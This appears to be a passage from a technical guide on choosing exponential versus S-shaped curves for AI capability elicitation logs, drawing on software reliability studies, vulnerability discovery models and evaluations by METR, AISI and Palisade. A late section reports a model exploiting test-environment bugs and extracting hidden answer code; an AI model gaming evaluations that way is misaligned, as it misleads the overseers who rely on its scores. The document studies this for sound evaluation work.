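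Huang and colleagues fitted the models to Release 1 from Tandem and to Ohba's record of a database application, in which testers found 328 faults over 19 weeks and 47.65 hours of computer time. On both records, the exponential model with logistic effort had the smallest mean squared error of the models compared. The delayed S-shaped model fitted better with logistic effort than without it, but less closely than the exponential model. These results support the objection, though only for two records.

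An evaluator who has logged the hours can judge the shape by plotting discoveries against hours, without a testing-effort function. The function becomes useful when she wants to turn a forecast in hours into a date.

### The axes open to an AI evaluator

Elicitation has no exact equivalent of execution time. At Tandem, computers ran the tests, so computer time was a fair measure of search effort. In elicitation, much of the search happens while an engineer reads transcripts and rewrites the scaffold, when the model may be idle. Lyu accepts staff time or test cases as substitutes when execution time is unavailable, and an AI evaluator has several such options.

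| Axis | What it hides | How it can distort the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Part-time starts, outages, days when nobody worked | A slow start looks like learning, and a pause looks like a plateau |
| Engineer-hours | Runs that continue overnight or in parallel, differences in skill | Machine work appears as a sudden jump |
| Attempts | The length of each attempt, and changes to the setup between attempts | Short early attempts make the start look slow |
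| Tokens | Time spent thinking and repairing, tokens wasted in loops | A switch to long runs makes the end look flat |
| Configurations tried | The size of each change, and how often the model ran with it | A trivial change counts as much as a major repair |

Day five of the six-day log illustrates the difference. The engineer solved four new tasks that day, as many as on any other day. But she made five attempts at each of 80 tasks, or 400 attempts, whereas one pass through the suite takes 80. Her pace had fallen to 0.8 discoveries per 80 attempts.

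Whether tokens can replace execution time as a good measure of effort depends on the tasks and the scaffold, because extra tokens do not always amount to extra search. In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding scaffolds, by measuring each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at its budget of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. On the hacking tasks that AISI tested a month later, models did solve additional tasks when given a larger budget.

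METR also raised the possibility that an agent will submit many answers just before its token budget runs out. The budget would then cause an upturn in the curve, so token counts may not be comparable across different budgets.

Performance can level off along one measure of effort while still improving a lot along another. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent in five separate ways: allowing more attempts at each task, allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt, having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure, retraining the model on its own successful runs, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. Within 8 hours of computation on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, the best method improved performance on 36 test tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

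Returns diminished as Wei and colleagues raised attempts from 1 to 10 and rounds from 10 to 30. In longer runs, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. But prompt rewriting solved more tasks than plain repetition, so a flat curve of repeated attempts would not have shown what better prompts could add. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise attempts and rounds until the results saturate, and that they show this saturation. The advice is sensible, but attempts and rounds are only two of the five axes.

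Measuring all effort in GPU-hours doesn't remove the problem, because retraining and workflow redesign use computation on separate practice tasks before the agent solves anything new in the test set. On a GPU-hour axis, that preparation could look like a learning phase.

An evaluator should choose the main measure of effort before she looks at the curve's shape, because she could make any rising curve exponential by stretching the effort axis where discoveries came quickly and compressing it where they came slowly. She should choose a measure whose units each contained about the same amount of searching. Engineer-hours probably come closest when engineers keep changing the setup, while attempts of equal length are better for repeated runs of a finished scaffold. These are judgements based on how the work is done, since nobody appears to have repeated Wood's comparison on an elicitation log.

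### Pooling several teams

A record that combines several teams contains several learning phases, which may have happened at different times. For example, in March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, hosted AI tracks at two hacking competitions. Teams entered agents to find "flags", secret strings that prove an agent has solved a challenge. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results separately for each agent.

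In the first competition, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Two of the four were CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and Imperturbable, whose developer had spent 17. The published curves measure time from the start of the event, and most of this work presumably came earlier, so they can't show how long each team took to learn. The tie also doesn't show that CAI's extra hours were wasted, because 20 challenges are too few to separate agents that solve nearly all of them. In the second competition, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's own three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov attribute Palisade's results to scaffolds that weren't designed to work with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

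Measuring effort by event time can also distort the end of a curve. *CAI* (2025), the developers' account, explains that the team captured 30 of the second competition's 77 flags in three hours and then switched its agents off. The event continued for days, so the flat end of CAI's curve doesn't show how many more flags the agents could have found.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI sped up between hours three and seven of a later 48-hour contest. It had 2,900 points after two hours and 11,700 after seven, so it averaged about 1,450 points an hour in the first two hours and 1,760 in the next five. This might be a slight S shape, but points are a poor substitute for a count of discoveries when some challenges are worth more than others.

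To see how pooling affects the curve's shape, suppose n teams start together, work independently, and each follow the delayed S-shaped model with the same b. A task counts as solved when any team solves it, so the teams' detection rates add. The pooled curve reaches its inflection point after 1/(b√n) calendar days, or √n/b team-days. With b = 0.4 per day, one team reaches it after 2.5 days. Four teams reach it after 1.25 days but use 5 team-days, because each team has to learn the AI model separately.

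Staggered starts distort the curve more. If a second team joins on day five, its detection rate is zero while the first team's is 0.27 per day. The rate per team-day immediately halves, which looks like the start of a plateau, and then recovers as the new team learns. If all teams have the same constant rate, the pooled curve stays exponential in team-hours even when they start at different times.

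New material can have a similar effect to new people. Wood combined the overlapping tests of Releases 2 and 3, and the curve turned upward at about 9,700 hours, when the new functions of Release 3 entered testing. Fitting the two stretches separately and then joining them predicted 33 remaining defects, and 28 appeared in the first year.

The measured advantage of AI assistance also depends on which teams are compared. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a November 2025 contest in which AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster, yet none solved more than 32 of the 36 challenges, while one human team solved them all. A steep start therefore does not always lead to a higher total. It is safer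 to plot each team's results against its own hours before pooling them.

### What to log from the first day

An evaluator can add hours up into weeks later, but she can't split a weekly total back into hours. For every run, she should record:

- the start and finish times, and the engineer-hours spent since the previous run on building, repairing and reading transcripts
- who did the work, and how many hours they had already spent on this model before the log began
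- the exact setup and what changed since the last run
- the attempts at each task, the tokens used, and any cap on tokens, turns or time
- every success, including repeats, with the time and the tokens used up to that point
- any tasks added to or removed from the suite, any outages, and the reason the work stopped

The setup belongs in the log even if the hours are accurate. Chen, Mathur and Rego found in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the choice of testing method changed the estimates from Musa's execution-time model. Likewise, how much testers can find in an hour may depend on whether they spend it on new tools or on rewording prompts.

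Wood found that weekly totals were detailed enough for Tandem, since assigning random times to the defects within each week made little difference to the fit. But those tests lasted three months or more, and a two-week elicitation project would have only two weekly totals. Its log should therefore record the time of each discovery, or at least the total for each half-day.

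## Signs that testers are still learning how to work the model

If discoveries still start slowly after the evaluator replots them against hours worked, she may have been learning how to work the model during that period. To find out, she needs to know why the model failed early on and whether her later changes removed those causes. She can't get either from the running count of discoveries, but she can learn a lot by reading failed transcripts and rerunning tasks with older setups.

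### METR's experience with o1-preview and o1

In September 2024 METR tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In these tests the model did not outperform the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on its capabilities. A few days of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

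METR later tested an early version of o1, the full model that followed. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), both models seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents. METR's standard scaffold asks the model for one command at a time. For o1, METR instead used triframe, a scaffold in which the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average score. METR put more elicitation work into o1 than into most other models in the study.

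These cases show that a new kind of model can need a new setup, but they don't establish an S-shaped curve. A large improvement within a few days fits either shape. It would suggest a learning phase only if the engineers found fewer tasks per hour at the start of those days than later. The fixable failures suggest that the curve had not levelled off when METR stopped.

METR also read 32 of o1's failed runs for the 2025 study. In half of them, o1 abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without proper checks. An engineer might fix some of these failures by telling the model how much of its budget remains and reminding it to check its work. Others may have come from tasks that were too hard, and METR notes that o1 may have failed on harder tasks than the older GPT-4 model used for comparison did.

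### Spurious and real failures

In its elicitation guidelines, METR sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A spurious failure can change a score a lot but has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small scaffold change, a little extra training or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the task instructions, or the model might wait for a human to approve its next step when nobody is there.

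A real failure has no obvious fix. For instance, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of information it read earlier. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would cause trouble on others. For example, if the model runs out of tokens because it checks every step, telling it to check less may introduce mistakes on other tasks.

METR suggests some ways to recognise spurious failures that come from the model's habits. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct these failures, and they should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. A model that sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low is more likely to have a real weakness in judgement.

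The guidelines recommend working on a separate development set of tasks before running the final test. The evaluator fixes or works around every spurious failure she finds there, then tries to address the other major causes of failure. She may stop after dealing with the five most important causes, even if new types of failure keep appearing. This limit is practical, but new types of failure suggest that the search may not be close to finished, so if she stops then, she should not treat a flat stretch in her curve as its ceiling.

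METR calls these recommendations informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behave as described. One METR researcher roughly estimated, from work on earlier models, that small amounts of effort fix only about half of the failures METR classes as spurious, so the share of spurious failures overstates how many tasks an engineer could quickly recover.

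The guidelines also let evaluators count a run as a success if only a spurious fault stopped it. For a discovery curve, repairing the fault and rerunning the task is better, because the model might then fail for a real reason. METR warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

### Following the share of fixable failures

To check for a learning phase, an evaluator can apply these labels to a random sample of failed transcripts every few days. If she is learning to work the model, fixable faults should be common at first and become rarer as she repairs them. If they are rare from the beginning, she has little to learn about the setup, and a slow start probably has another cause.

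How this affects the curve depends on both the share of blocked tasks and how fast it falls. Suppose a setup fault completely blocks a share f of the tasks that the model could solve but has not solved yet. If testers find each unblocked task at a constant rate b, the overall detection rate is b(1 − f), and the curve bends upward only when

−f′(t) > b(1 − f(t))²

The left side is how fast the share of blocked tasks falls. When most tasks are blocked, even a slow fall bends the curve upward. The table uses invented samples and a rate b of 0.2 per day, and assumes that f falls steadily between samples.

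| Day | Blocked share, f | Daily fall needed for an upward bend | Actual daily fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.8 points | 12.5 points until day 3 |
| 3 | 45% | 6.1 points | 8.3 points from here to day 6 |
| 6 | 20% | 12.8 points | 8.3 points up to this day |

In this example the inflection point comes just after day four. If the engineer had repaired nothing, f would have stayed at 70%, the detection rate would have stayed at 0.06 per day, and the curve would have been exponential. A high share of fixable failures therefore means that the learning phase is not over, or has not begun, even if the record is concave. If the share is high late in an evaluation, further repairs could make the curve steeper again.

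The share she sees in transcripts will usually be lower than f, because some failures come from tasks the model could not solve with any setup. If 50 of a suite's 80 tasks are out of reach, fixable faults could block most of the other 30 and still cause only a minority of the failures. So a low share across the whole suite is weaker evidence against a learning phase than a low share on tasks the model should be able to solve. METR lists a low success rate on fairly easy tasks as a warning that something may be wrong with the elicitation.

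With 20 transcripts a day, a fall from 14 with fixable faults on day one to 4 on day six is too large to put down to chance, but a fall from 14 to 11 could easily be chance. The evaluator may also get better at recognising faults during the week, which would hide part of the improvement. She can guard against this by having someone else label all the transcripts at the end, in random order and without dates.

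### Rerunning tasks with the old setup

The labels depend on judgement, but a rerun tests directly whether a change to the setup made a difference. Suppose the model first solves a task on day four, after the engineer has given it a file for notes. The notes may have helped, or the model may have had a 10% chance per attempt all along and happened to succeed. If so, 20 more attempts with the old setup would solve the task at least once 88% of the time.

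The new setup also needs 20 fresh attempts. The engineer picked the task because the new setup had just solved it, so counting that first success would favour the new setup. If both setups solve newly discovered tasks about equally often, her changes have done little and the discoveries came from repeated attempts. Repeated attempts with a fixed setup give a concave expected curve, so a slow start in that case probably reflects chance or uneven effort.

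Running the new setup on an older model can show whether the engineer has learned something specific to the new one. METR recommends trying the whole evaluation procedure on a reference model whose abilities are familiar. If a repair helps both models equally, it probably fixed a general fault in the tools or tasks. Such a repair could still produce an S-shaped curve for the new model, but the next evaluation would start with the fault already fixed.

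When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but also raised the older GPT-5's by the same proportion, about 28%. METR cautioned that the procedure was biased because it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. An evaluator should also read some successful runs, since a fault can make a task too easy.

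### How much the setup can change a score

A learning phase is plausible only if a better setup makes a large enough difference. Jason Starace measured that difference in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a June 2026 comparison of three scaffolds and five models. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used its two easier levels and gave each pairing of scaffold and model three attempts per question.

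The simplest of the three scaffolds, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a full plan before it acts. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater but 56% with ReAct.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds did shrink across Anthropic's models, from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable, was also the most sensitive. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Level 2 gap of 17 points and GPT-5.5 one of only 6. A team that has evaluated one strong model therefore can't assume that the next will be insensitive to its setup.

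These figures leave out runs that ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code the published client software could not read. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, Opus's Level 2 gap between scaffolds fell from 28 points to 14.

ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the gaps might be smaller with it on.

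The study also can't show when an evaluator would find the better scaffold, because it ran finished scaffolds side by side. A 28-point gap on 86 questions is about 24 questions. An engineer who began with the best scaffold would gain those questions on day one and see a concave curve, while one who began with ReAct and switched on day five would see a jump on day five. The study's results are consistent with both curves. A dated account of scaffold development, such as Palisade's four weeks of agent design, is more useful for this question.

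### Reasons to expect a fast start

Evaluators rarely start from scratch. METR's 2025 study lists the scaffolds for twelve models, and ten of them used the same basic scaffold with at most minor changes. METR had developed that scaffold on separate tasks, so much of the learning happened before the scored runs. An evaluator who reuses a scaffold this way is close to having the settled method that the exponential model assumes.

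Experience with a scaffold also seems to improve results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its own long-used scaffold appeared to do better than OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gave an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. METR's scaffold also appeared to beat a simple new one that its engineers had worked on much less. The comparison was rough because METR could not run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

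Strong models may need less elaborate scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared scaffolds on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, giving each the same model, hardware and time. By far the largest gain came from letting the model directly read and write files and run code. Once the strongest models tested had this access, a single session with a few simple tools matched or beat four specialised open-source scaffolds.

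More complex agent setups sometimes made results worse. On 14 of the tasks, the simple agent earned a medal in 55.7% of cases, but running three agents in parallel and letting them message each other lowered the rate to 33.3%. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the specialised scaffolds did better on average, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

This result and the large gaps on GAIA could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Brilliantov and colleagues tested tasks that suit a coding agent, and their simple agent already had the most important tools. If an evaluator supplies such tools on the first day, the largest gain comes at the start and later work on the scaffold adds little, so the curve is concave. A slow start is more likely if the first setup lacks an important tool, or if the model behaves differently from the models the scaffold was built for.

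Developers can also tell evaluators what they have learned. In mid-2025, METR began to use an assurance checklist, a set of questions about a model's training and abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. The assurance also covered only known techniques, so evaluators could still discover one that OpenAI had missed.

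METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such advice can remove much of the early trial and error, but Codex's weak result the previous November shows that a developer's preferred scaffold does not suit every set of tasks.

Testers usually solve easy tasks first, which makes the early part of the curve steep. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy hacking challenges, 30% on medium, 39% on hard and 0% on "elite", the most difficult group. Easy challenges would dominate an early count. But the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so an evaluator can't predict the order of discoveries from difficulty labels alone.

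A concave start is more likely than an S shape when a team reuses a good scaffold on a model similar to earlier ones. An S shape becomes more plausible when the model is of a new kind, as o1-preview was, or when the testers are new to the work, much as attackers may need time to learn a new program.

### What recent evaluations add

Recent evaluations give some information about timing, but mostly about the model's effort rather than the testers'. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. The model's performance kept improving with a larger token budget, but only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found in its May 2026 trends report that performance on its simulated networks would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. Neither result shows whether another week of engineering by the testers would have helped.

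The two weeks also included a delay that could look like a learning phase. METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main results on runs after that warning. If it had plotted its valid results against days since first access, the curve would have been flat for the first eight days.

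Some models may show almost no slow start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. When a model succeeds this reliably, evaluators can learn little about the shape of a discovery curve from repeated runs and need harder tasks.

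Cheating can also distort the curve. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

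Whether an evaluator counts successes that exploit a loophole could create or remove an S shape in a discovery log. A model that learns of a loophole through a new tool might appear to solve a dozen tasks in an afternoon, and the curve would turn upward even though the abilities she wants to measure had not improved. She should remove such successes before judging the curve's shape, but keep a record of them in case she was wrong to exclude them.

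### A checklist for the log

Reruns are the strongest evidence in this checklist because they compare setups directly. The scaffold's history and the testers' experience are weaker evidence, useful mainly for setting expectations before the work begins. No single entry is enough to establish a learning phase.

| Log entry | Supports a learning phase | Counts against a learning phase |
|---|---|---|
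| Reruns of newly solved tasks | The old setup rarely solves them and the new one often does | Both setups solve them about equally often |
| Causes of failure | Fixable faults are common early and become rarer | Fixable faults are rare from the first day |
| Discoveries per hour | The pace rises after repairs | The pace falls from the start, or rises only by the calendar |
| Effect of each repair | One repair helps with many kinds of task | Most changes help with one task or none |
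| Easy tasks | The model fails many until the engineer repairs the setup | The model solves most on the first day |
| History of the scaffold | The engineer builds it while the log is running | The team reuses it from a similar model with few changes |
| Testers' experience | They are new to this kind of model | They know its predecessor or have useful advice from the developer |
| Interruptions | The slow stretch remains after removing lost time | The slow stretch matches an outage or a faulty version of the model |
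| Cheating | The pace still rises after removing false successes | The rise disappears after removing them |

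## Which shape has fitted past software and security data

If an evaluator can't tell from her own log which shape fits, she can check which has usually fitted similar records. Software researchers have compared the curves on several large collections of defect data, and security researchers have done the same for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker get past a program's defences. The vulnerability records are useful here because the people searching are often outsiders who first have to learn how the program works.

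### Average error and average bias

Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma (1992), in *Predictability of software-reliability models*, scored models on how well they predict, using data from large and small projects. Suppose testers have found D defects by the end of testing. At each of n earlier points, an analyst fits the model to the data so far and uses it to estimate D, which gives the estimates D₁ to Dₙ. Malaiya's 2020 course slides define the two scores as

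average error = (1/n) Σ |Dᵢ − D| / D

average bias = (1/n) Σ (Dᵢ − D) / D

Average error counts every miss, while average bias lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. If testers eventually found 100 defects and a model's estimates along the way were 60, 80, 130 and 110, the average error would be 25% and the average bias −5%. The model would be inaccurate but only slightly biased towards underestimates.

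The logarithmic model predicted well on most of the data sets. The delayed S-shaped model fitted some of them well but generally predicted poorly. According to the slides, the exponential model was moderately accurate, and both it and the logarithmic model tended to underestimate the final count.

In one example from the slides, testers recorded 104 failures in 12 hours of computer time, but the exponential model fitted to those data gives a total of 101.5, fewer than they had already found. Seven of the failures came in the last hour, and Malaiya mentions a change of test strategy as one source of trouble.

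D is the number of defects found by the end of testing, not the number in the program. A good score therefore shows that a model can forecast the rest of a test, which is easier than estimating the total that unlimited effort would find. The same is true of the other prediction tests in this section.

### Fit and prediction on fifty data sets

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared eight models on 50 data sets. Of these data sets, 22 came from system testing, 10 from software already in use, and 18 from versions of four open-source projects. To test prediction, they fitted each model to the first two thirds of a data set and forecast the last third.

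A forecast counts as good in the table if the curve fitted the first part of the data closely (an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit) and then predicted the final count to within 10%. The table groups the system-test and in-use records as "industrial". The Gompertz curve is a general S-shaped growth curve whose pace peaks when 37% of the total has been found, compared with 50% for the logistic curve.

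| Model | Industrial: could fit | Industrial: good forecast | Open source: could fit | Open source: good forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 32 of 32 | 17 | 18 of 18 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 31 | 14 | 18 | 7 |
| Logistic | 29 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Exponential | 29 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 29 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Gompertz | 16 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

How well a model fitted a record was a poor guide to how well it forecast. The exponential and delayed S-shaped models each fitted 29 of the 32 industrial records, but the exponential made nearly twice as many good forecasts. Almost every model fitted the open-source records very closely, but none forecast even half of the final counts to within 10%. In Ullah and colleagues' results for these records, the Gompertz model had 8 successes out of 18 and the inflection model had 7, although the paper concludes that both predicted well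 on all the open-source data.

Forecasts could also be accurate for a while and then go wrong. On eight open-source records, the delayed S-shaped model's forecasts were off by less than 10% on average over the last third of the record, but the error at the end was below 10% on only one of the eight.

The inflection model's good results are weak evidence for S-shaped discovery, because its curve can also be concave. Without the fitted values of β, we can't tell how many of those results came from S-shaped curves.

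The logarithmic model performed best on industrial data but tied for worst on open-source data, where it overestimated the final defect counts. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users and reviewers may be slow to respond to a new open-source release, which would make the curve S-shaped. But they dated these defects by when people reported them, so having few early users would produce the same shape even without any learning.

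### Larger collections and more flexible curves

The 2022 study *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* fitted nine models to 88 projects with about 384,000 defects. It did not test prediction. The log-logistic model had the highest average R², at 0.979, and the Weibull and inflection models had averages close to that. The exponential model averaged 0.935, and the delayed S-shaped model had the lowest average, at 0.896.

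The log-logistic model's formula is a(λt)^κ / (1 + (λt)^κ). The study classes it as S-shaped, but it has an inflection point only if κ is above 1. At κ = 1 it is the long-tailed concave curve a·t/(t + h), with h = 1/λ. The model could therefore have ranked first because the data had a long tail of hard-to-find defects as easily as because discovery started slowly.

Comparing the exponential and delayed S-shaped models is fairer because each has two parameters. Averaging R² over all 88 projects hides a split between kinds of software. The exponential model had the higher average R² in four of the eight kinds, including monitoring tools and software for developers, while the delayed S-shaped model had the higher average in the other four, including operating system tools and web software.

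Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, fitted six models to the first half of 60 data sets. The Gompertz curve had the smallest error on 19, a generalised exponential on 16, the inflection model on 13, the logistic on 10, the delayed S-shaped model on 2 and the plain exponential on none.

These results are weaker evidence against concave curves than they appear, because the scoring had no penalty for extra parameters. The generalised exponential and the inflection model both include the plain exponential as a special case, so the plain exponential could beat them only if their fits failed. On at least ten data sets, the inflection model's error was identical to the exponential's, which suggests that the fitted β was about 0.

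Fitting the exponential failed on about half of the data sets. This usually happens when a record is straight or bends upward, because the best-fitting total is then infinite. Many of these records probably showed no slowdown in their first half, which is some evidence for slow or steady starts in software testing.

Choosing the model with the best early fit gave a median error of 15.5% over the second half of the record. Kim and colleagues warn that the best fit to early data does not guarantee the best forecast. Their collection overlaps with the one Ullah and colleagues used (both include Wood's Tandem releases), so the two studies are not independent.

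### The logistic model of security flaws

Curves for security flaws go by the name of vulnerability discovery models. The best-known S-shaped one comes from Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*. If Ω is the number of flaws found by time t and B is the total, then

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

Ω(t) = B / (1 + BCe^(−ABt))

A sets the speed and C sets the starting count. B − Ω is the number of flaws left, so the detection rate per remaining flaw is AΩ, which is proportional to the number already found. The equation is the limiting case of Ohba's inflection model in which almost no flaws are detectable at the start.

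The curve has three phases. In the learning phase, few people are looking at the program and discoveries are rare. In the linear phase, discoveries arrive at a fairly steady rate, which peaks at AB²/4 when half the total has been found. In the saturation phase, the rate drops because fewer flaws remain and people lose interest in an ageing product. The linear phase can be defined as the period between the two inflection points of the discovery rate. This period lasts 2.63/(AB), during which the share of flaws found rises from 21% to 79% of the total.

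Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the slow start mainly to a lack of attention, because attackers and security researchers gain little from studying a new operating system with few users. They measured time in calendar months, so their learning phase may largely reflect uneven effort. They had also proposed a version that measures effort by how many computers run the system and for how long. It fitted very well, but the data it needs are hard to collect.

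One study compared the logistic model with four others on three operating systems. For Windows 95, which had 50 known flaws and was late in its life, only the logistic model passed a test of fit. For Red Hat Linux 6.2, four of the five models passed, and the logistic scored best even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Windows XP was still fairly new and its discovery curve was almost straight, so a simple curve that bends upward without limit scored better than the logistic.

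The Windows XP data also show that the total number of flaws is hard to estimate from a straight discovery curve. Searchers had found 88 flaws. The logistic model estimated a total of about 108 and the exponential model about 5,629, yet both passed the goodness-of-fit test.

### The honeymoon effect

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, looked only at the beginning of the curve. For 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, they measured the "honeymoon", the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw that attackers could exploit. The median honeymoon was 110 days. They also compared the honeymoon with the gap between the first and second flaws.

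The first gap was longer than the second in 62% of releases. If flaws turned up at random at a constant rate, this would happen half the time. If each of N flaws had the same fixed detection rate, as in the exponential model, it would happen in (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of cases, always less than half. The result therefore points towards an S shape, but the evidence is weaker than 700 independent releases would provide, because releases of the same program share code and flaws.

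The size of the effect is unclear. Clark and colleagues report that the median ratio of the first gap to the second was 1.54, but they also give medians of 1.23 for open-source software and 1.48 for closed-source. An overall median should fall between the medians of its two groups, and 1.54 is higher than both. The results also vary by year, and the first gap was longer in only 50% of releases in 2001 and 49% in 2004.

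Their main explanation is that attackers were already familiar with old code. They found that 77% of first flaws also affected earlier versions, so these flaws had gone unreported through at least one release. When the first flaw was in old code, the ratio of the first gap to the second was about half as large as when it was in new code, as one would expect if attackers who knew the old code had less to learn.

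Some flaws were already public before the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues accounted for these, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical slow start disappeared. An AI evaluator who begins by trying everything that worked on the previous model is in a similar position.

Clark and colleagues suggest another possible cause besides familiarity. The first flaw may attract other attackers to the program, which would raise the effort per day without anyone becoming more skilled. They also stopped at the fourth flaw, so their data don't show where the curve levels off. They consider their results consistent with an S shape but not with the logistic model's three phases.

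### Browser flaws month by month

A model that fits a finished record well may not have been useful earlier. Nguyen and Massacci (2012), in *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested six models on 17 browser releases and found the logistic model best overall. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), they extended the test to eight models and 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They refitted every model each month and checked its forecasts against later data.

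Each fit scored 1 if it was good, 0.5 if the test was inconclusive and 0 if the test rejected it. A model counted as adequate if its average score was at least 0.5.

| Months of data | Best model for forecasts up to a year ahead |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 | Straight line |
| 12 to 36 | Logistic |

No model was adequate for forecasts 24 months ahead. Even the straight line barely met the standard when forecasting a full year from a young browser's record. The exponential model's fit fell below the standard after about 15 months.

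The scores are rough because Nguyen and Massacci applied their test to cumulative counts. Each month's count includes all the earlier ones, so a long run of close values is weaker evidence than it appears. The ranking is still informative because they applied the same test to every model.

The straight line did well early on, but it can't be used to estimate a total because it never levels off. The S-shaped models became useful only after a year or more of data. An evaluator can't convert months of browser data into engineer-hours, but she may also be unable to estimate a total if she stops while discoveries are still arriving steadily.

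The study also shows that the definition of a discovery can change the curve. One memory flaw in Firefox 13 has one entry in Mozilla's advisories but three in the US national database. A fixed suite of tasks avoids this ambiguity.

### Where AI evaluators fall

On records from in-house software testing, the logarithmic model has predicted best and the delayed S-shaped model has done badly. In-house testers often know the product, may work near its designers, and can measure effort in hours of testing. Outside attackers start with less knowledge, and their records show more signs of a slow start. But nearly all of the security data use calendar time, so a slow start could reflect either learning or growing interest in a product.

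AI evaluators fall between these groups. Unlike testers, they have no specification that tells them how a new model will behave, and they may have to find out by trial and error. But they usually start with a scaffold and a list of tricks from earlier models. They also work more steadily than attackers and can log their effort. Plotting discoveries against hours worked should remove much of the slow start that the security studies found.

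Starting odds of about two to one in favour of a concave curve seem reasonable for a team that reuses a good scaffold on a familiar kind of model. Even odds seem better for a team new to the work, or for a model unlike its predecessors. These figures are judgements, since no study has counted how often elicitation curves take each shape. The starting odds matter most when the log is short. The six-day log from the first section was about 1.2 times as probable under the concave curve as under the S-shaped one, so it would move odds of two to one to about 2.4 to one.

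The software results are also a reason to be wary of the delayed S-shaped model, even when a slow start seems likely. The inflection model can represent a slow start too, and it correctly forecast more final counts on both industrial and open-source data.

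## Fitting both shapes and testing which one holds

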